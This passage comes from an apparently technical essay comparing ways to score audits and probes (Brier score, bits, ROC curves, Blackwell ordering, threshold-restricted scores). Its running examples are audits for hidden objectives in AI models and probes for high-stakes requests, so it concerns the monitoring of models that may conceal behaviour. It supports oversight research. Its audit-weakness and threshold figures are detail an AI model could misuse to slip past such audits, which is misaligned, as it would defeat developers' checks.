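B is better if the worse mistake is less than 2.5 times as bad as the other, and A is better above that ratio. Between thresholds of 20% and 80%, B is ahead on both strict scores, by 0.278 bits to 0.203 and by 0.090 to 0.063 in Brier reduction. Outside that range, B adds nothing to either score, while A gains another 0.097 bits and 0.012 in Brier reduction. Over all thresholds, A therefore leads by 0.300 bits to 0.278, but B still leads in Brier reduction, by 0.090 to 0.075.

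Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% each probability falls, so it can also miss differences between ways of combining evidence. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares rules for merging two probabilities about the same question. Suppose an auditor gives a hidden objective a probability of 0.3 and a probe gives it 0.8. Averaging them yields 0.55, which is right if only one source applies to this case and each is equally likely to be that one. Multiplying the odds yields 0.63, which is right if the sources have independent evidence and both started from even odds. The two rules lead to the same action at a threshold of 50% but to different actions at 60%.

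Hand showed that the AUC of a calibrated classifier also averages losses over thresholds, but takes the thresholds from the classifier's own scores. At an even prior, AUC is 1 minus this average loss. Audit A leaves the probability at 50% in 70% of cases, and its loss at a 50% threshold is 0.35. It has no loss at its other two thresholds, 0 and 1, so its AUC is $1 - 0.7 \times 0.35 = 0.755$. B's thresholds are 20% and 80%, where its loss is 0.20, so its AUC is 0.80. B has the higher AUC even though A's loss at those same two thresholds is only 0.14.

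Hand calls this dependence on the classifier "absurd", and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) also describes the implied distribution of costs as undesirable. The objection applies to independent decisions. If a team has time to investigate only a fixed number of models but doesn't yet know that number, the ranking is what matters, and *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* recommends AUC for that situation.

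### The prior can reverse the ranking too

The table below repeats the comparison for a developer who starts with a 5% probability that the model is affected. Neither audit has changed.

| Measure | Audit A | Audit B | Better audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.086 | 0.056 | A |
| Brier reduction (one-term) | 0.0143 | 0.0046 | A |
| Gain in accuracy | 0.015 | 0 | A |
| Cost saved | 0.285 | 0.57 | B |

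Three of the four verdicts have reversed. A is better by the Brier score at any prior below about 26% or above about 74%, and B is better in between.

To see why, write $t$ for an audit's hit rate and $f$ for its false-alarm rate. A developer who acts on its flags has an expected loss proportional to

$$(1-t) + kf, \qquad k = \frac{r/(1-r)}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is the prior. The prior and the costs affect the comparison only through $k$, the odds at the threshold divided by the prior odds. B is better than A when $k$ is between 0.4 and 2.5, so that the threshold odds are within a factor of 2.5 of the prior odds. With a 5% prior and a 5% threshold, $k$ is exactly 1. The developer has no preference between releasing and holding back, and even a fallible verdict is useful. With an even prior and a 5% threshold, $k$ is 1/19, and only near-certainty that the model is clean would change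 the decision.

A researcher therefore can't settle the matter by using one measure everywhere. Feldman (1972), in *Some Properties of Bayesian Orderings of Experiments*, studies rankings that fix one uncertainty function and require an experiment to do at least as well as another at every prior. Such rankings are generally partial. For example, the Brier score leaves A and B unranked if both a 5% prior and an even prior are possible.

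### When every measure agrees

Some pairs of signals, those ranked by the Blackwell order, have the same ranking under every measure. In each such pair, one signal is at least as valuable for every decision and reduces expected uncertainty at least as much under every concave measure. By Blackwell's theorem, which QuantEcon sets out in full, both conditions are equivalent to being able to reproduce the other signal by adding random noise to the better one, without knowing the truth. This noise condition implies the other two for the same reason that processing a signal can't add information, but the converse is harder to prove.

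One of QuantEcon's examples can be read as an audit that reports "suspicious", "unclear" or "fine", with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for affected models and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for clean ones. If the auditor must give a yes-or-no verdict and tosses a coin when the report is "unclear", the verdict is right 75% of the time. The coin adds only noise, so the three-way report is at least as good as the yes-or-no verdict under every measure.

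| Measure, at an even prior | Three-way report | Yes-or-no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.286 | 0.189 |
| Brier reduction (one-term) | 0.089 | 0.0625 |
| Gain in accuracy | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two signals have equal accuracy because a developer with a 50% threshold can do no better than guess when the report is "unclear". A developer with a 20% threshold would hold back the unclear cases, but could not identify them from the verdict alone. Strict scores separate the two signals because they give some weight to such developers. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) describes a similar case in which two forecasting systems never issue a probability above 50%. Any score with all its weight on thresholds above 50% rates them equally, even though one makes the best possible use of its evidence and the other distorts it.

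The measures agree that the three-way report is at least as good as the verdict, but they disagree about how much it adds. It provides 51% more bits and 43% more Brier reduction, but no more accuracy. If it also costs more than the verdict, the developer can't use Blackwell's theorem to decide whether to buy it.

For a yes-or-no target, the ROC curve is enough to check the condition. By choosing at random between two thresholds, an auditor can reach any point on the straight line between their points on the curve, so the comparison should use a curve in which straight lines replace any dents. One signal is at least as good as another in Blackwell's sense if and only if its adjusted ROC curve is never below the other's, a criterion stated in *Channel Polarization through the Lens of Blackwell Measures* (2018).

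This follows from the expression $(1-t)+kf$, which the developer minimizes for each $k$ by choosing a point on the curve. A curve that is nowhere lower than another offers at least as good a point for every $k$. If one curve drops below the other somewhere, a straight line separates some point on the other curve from all of the first, and the line's slope is a value of $k$ for which the first curve's signal is worse. The prior and threshold affect the expression only through $k$, so checking every threshold at one prior covers every other prior except 0 and 1. This is why Blackwell's ranking doesn't depend on the prior, as Börgers (2023) points out in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance with Only Two States of the World*.

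The ROC curves of audits A and B cross twice, at false-alarm rates of 10% and 60%. Their value curves also cross twice, at thresholds of 28.6% and 71.4%. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the ROC curves of any two calibrated forecasts cross the same number of times as their value curves.

The threshold test isn't enough for a target with three or more values, such as which of 14 hidden behaviours a model has. A researcher can then test the noise condition directly with QuantEcon's code, which searches for a set of random substitutions that turns one signal's table of result probabilities into the other's.

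### Plotting value against threshold

The practical test is to plot $V(r)$ for both signals on the same axes. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) calls the underlying plot of expected loss against threshold a Murphy diagram, and describes a version that, like $V(r)$, uses the base-rate forecast as its reference. If one curve is never below the other, the choice of measure can't reverse the ranking. If the curves cross, some pair of proper scores will rank the signals differently, and the crossing points show which signal is better for which decisions. *Sensitivity Measures Based on Scoring Functions* (2022) recommends the same approach for comparing sources of information about numerical targets, because different scores can rank the sources differently.

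The plot can use either the forecaster's own probabilities or probabilities recalculated from the results. The two can support different conclusions, as Dimitriadis and colleagues' comparison of solar flare forecasts shows. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecast has a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's, at 0.184 against 0.193. But the Korean forecast's logarithmic score is infinite, because it gave zero probability to an outcome that occurred, while Trinity's is 0.587. In the raw curves, Trinity's forecast has the lower loss at thresholds up to about 30%, and the Korean forecast does above 50%.

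But the disagreement is about calibration. Once both forecasts are recalibrated, Trinity's improves on the base rate by more under all three of the scores that Dimitriadis and colleagues report:

| Improvement over the base rate, after recalibration | Korean forecast | Trinity forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.035 | 0.052 |
| Logarithmic (natural units) | 0.085 | 0.128 |
| Zero-one | 0.036 | 0.071 |

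They recalibrated on the same data they scored, which makes both forecasts look somewhat better than they are. A researcher who finds a reversal between two probes should make this check first, because recalibrating a probe is much easier than finding a better one.

If a reversal remains, the next step is to leave out the thresholds that nobody would use. *A Consequentialist Critique* gives a short formula for averaging the loss over thresholds between $a$ and $b$ only:

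$$\frac{1}{b-a}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(x-\mathrm{clip}(q)\big)^2 - \big(x-\mathrm{clip}(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $x$ is 1 or 0, and clipping replaces any number below $a$ with $a$ and any number above $b$ with $b$. All forecasts below $a$ then get the same score, as do all forecasts above $b$, so the restricted score is proper but not strictly proper.

The paper applies this to models that predict breast cancer, where recommended thresholds for preventive treatment range from 1.66% to 3%. It compares an ordinary model with a version adjusted during training to a 2% threshold.

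| Score (lower is better) | Ordinary model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, all thresholds | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| Log loss, all thresholds | 0.155 | 0.193 |
| Brier, 1.66% to 3% | 0.000662 | 0.000545 |
| Log loss, 1.66% to 3% | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |

The Brier score and log loss agree in every row, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. Changing the range of thresholds reverses the ranking. The adjusted model is worse overall because its losses rise steeply at high thresholds, which are irrelevant to this treatment.

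The developer can set the range for an audit by asking how many clean models they would hold back to stop one affected model. If the answer is between 5 and 50, the threshold is between 2% and 17%. At an even prior, audit A is better throughout this range and B is worthless. At a 5% prior, B is better for every ratio from 7.6 to 47.5, which is nearly the whole range. In this case the developer should put more effort into estimating the prior than the ratio.

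A range gives equal weight to every threshold inside it. Someone who knows more can weight them unevenly, as *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) proposes for clinical predictions. Without such knowledge, crossing curves can leave the comparison unresolved. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017) acknowledges this drawback and calls for more guidance on choosing a score when someone needs a complete ranking.

A researcher can score auditors who won't state a probability by drawing a threshold at random for each model and asking whether the auditor's probability is above it. This works because the loss at a threshold depends only on which side of it the auditor's probability falls. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) proves that such answers give an unbiased estimate of a proper score, though with extra variance.

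### V-shaped scores and the worst case

Guo and colleagues suggest a different way to deal with uncertain costs. They use *V-shaped* scores, each of which represents one threshold decision with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The threshold, which they call the kink, is $\mu$. In the notation above, a signal's value under the V-shaped score is

$$\Delta(\mu) = \frac{V(\mu)}{2\max(\mu,\,1-\mu)}$$

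They cite Hu and Wu's result that if one signal has at least as much value as another at every kink, it is also at least as good in Blackwell's sense. This is the same test as comparing value curves, but on a different scale.

They also define a robust value for a single signal, which is the smallest $\Delta(\mu)$ over all kinks from 0 to 1, but this minimum is always zero. A false alarm carries no penalty at $\mu = 0$, so the observer should act regardless of the signal, and a miss carries no penalty at $\mu = 1$, so the observer should never act. Even a perfect audit therefore has no value at either endpoint. Excluding the endpoints doesn't solve the problem, because the value still shrinks towards zero near them. For example, at an even prior and a threshold of 0.1%, a perfect audit has a value of only 0.0005.

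The worst case is informative only over a stated range of thresholds. For thresholds from 5% to 50% at an even prior, the smallest value is 0.008 for audit A, 0 for B and 0.026 for a perfect audit. These figures are small partly because a false alarm matters little at a 5% threshold. Dividing by the value of a perfect audit at the same threshold removes this effect, and *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* describes a plot based on such a ratio. A achieves 30% of a perfect audit's value at every threshold, while B ranges from 0% to 60%.

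A therefore has the better worst case over this range. If the range is 30% to 50%, B does, with a smallest share of 33%. A worst-case figure depends on the range as much as an average does, and often on only one end of it.

Guo and colleagues' toxic-comments audit uses accuracy, so its results apply only to a 50% threshold. The value of the explanations levelled off after three features, but the fourth and fifth could still help a developer with a lower threshold, just as the "unclear" report did. Their clustering algorithm chooses its clusters to maximise the payoff, so it would have to be rerun for each new threshold.

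### A reversal in a published probe

Gao's two thresholds for detecting high-stakes requests are a small example of a reversal. One catches 50.0% of these requests with 0.99% false positives, and the other catches 64.6% with 1.99%. In the table, each threshold is a separate flag at a 1% base rate, and a third column is for an observer who sees both flags.

| Share removed | Strict flag | Loose flag | Both |
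|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 27% | 32% | 33% |
| Brier | 16.3% | 15.2% | 18.1% |
| Zero-one error | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cost, if a miss is 5 times as bad as a false alarm | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| Cost, if a miss is 10 times as bad | 40% | 45% | 45% |

The loose flag provides more bits, but the strict flag has the better Brier score, so a paper's recommendation would depend on which measure it reported. The two flags are equally valuable when a miss is about 6.8 times as bad as a false alarm. The Brier result is fragile, since a false positive rate of 1.09% instead of 0.99% would erase the strict flag's lead. Seeing both flags is at least as good as seeing either one alone under every measure, as Blackwell's theorem requires.

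Gao's strict flag is better on both rates than the flag from McKenzie and colleagues' probe, which caught 43% of such requests at a 1% false positive rate. If both teams had tested on the same requests, Gao's flag would be better under every measure. That still wouldn't show which probe is better, because each probe's score contains more information than a single flag. The ROC curve for McKenzie and colleagues' probe could be higher at a looser threshold, such as the one they suggest for a first filter. Checking this would require both probes' ROC curves, measured on the same data.

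### What to report

For a yes-or-no target, a report on a probe or an audit should include the following figures, so that readers can calculate any of the measures.

1. The target, the unit that counts as one case, and the number of positive and negative cases.
2. The prior or base rate. If nobody knows it, the report should give results for several values.
3. The hit rate and false-alarm rate at several thresholds, or the whole ROC curve. An audit that gives only a verdict has one pair of rates, and an audit with an "unclear" result needs the frequency of every result for affected and clean models.
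4. The range of plausible thresholds, with the costs behind it. Researchers should set this range before they see the results.
5. The value curve over that range for the signal and for its rival or baseline, with an interval for the difference. The report should state whether the curves use raw or recalibrated probabilities.
6. A headline figure with its score and its baseline. If the curves cross within the range, the threshold at which they cross should come next to it.

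The interval matters most for audits. Audits A and B differ by 0.15 in accuracy at an even prior. If we tested each on a separate group of 20 models, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.14, so the test could easily rank them in the wrong order.

When the costs are known, the avoided cost is the most useful main figure to report, and other readers can use the rates in the third item to substitute their own costs. Otherwise, the choice between bits and Brier reduction depends on how much weight to give very low and very high thresholds.

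Comparing avoided costs across different decisions also requires choosing how to value information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* compares two methods, the increase in expected utility and the highest price worth paying. In one example, two departments of a company are equally averse to risk. One must decide whether to accept a gamble with equal chances of winning or losing \$1,000. The other must choose between a sure \$1,000 and a gamble with a 90% chance of winning \$2,000 and a 10% chance of losing \$2,000. For some levels of risk aversion, knowing the outcome of the first gamble in advance adds more expected utility, but knowing the outcome of the second is worth a higher price. The paper proves that the two methods are guaranteed to agree across decisions only if the organisation is risk-neutral. A risk-averse laboratory that divides an audit budget between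 several release decisions should therefore compare the highest price it would pay for each audit.
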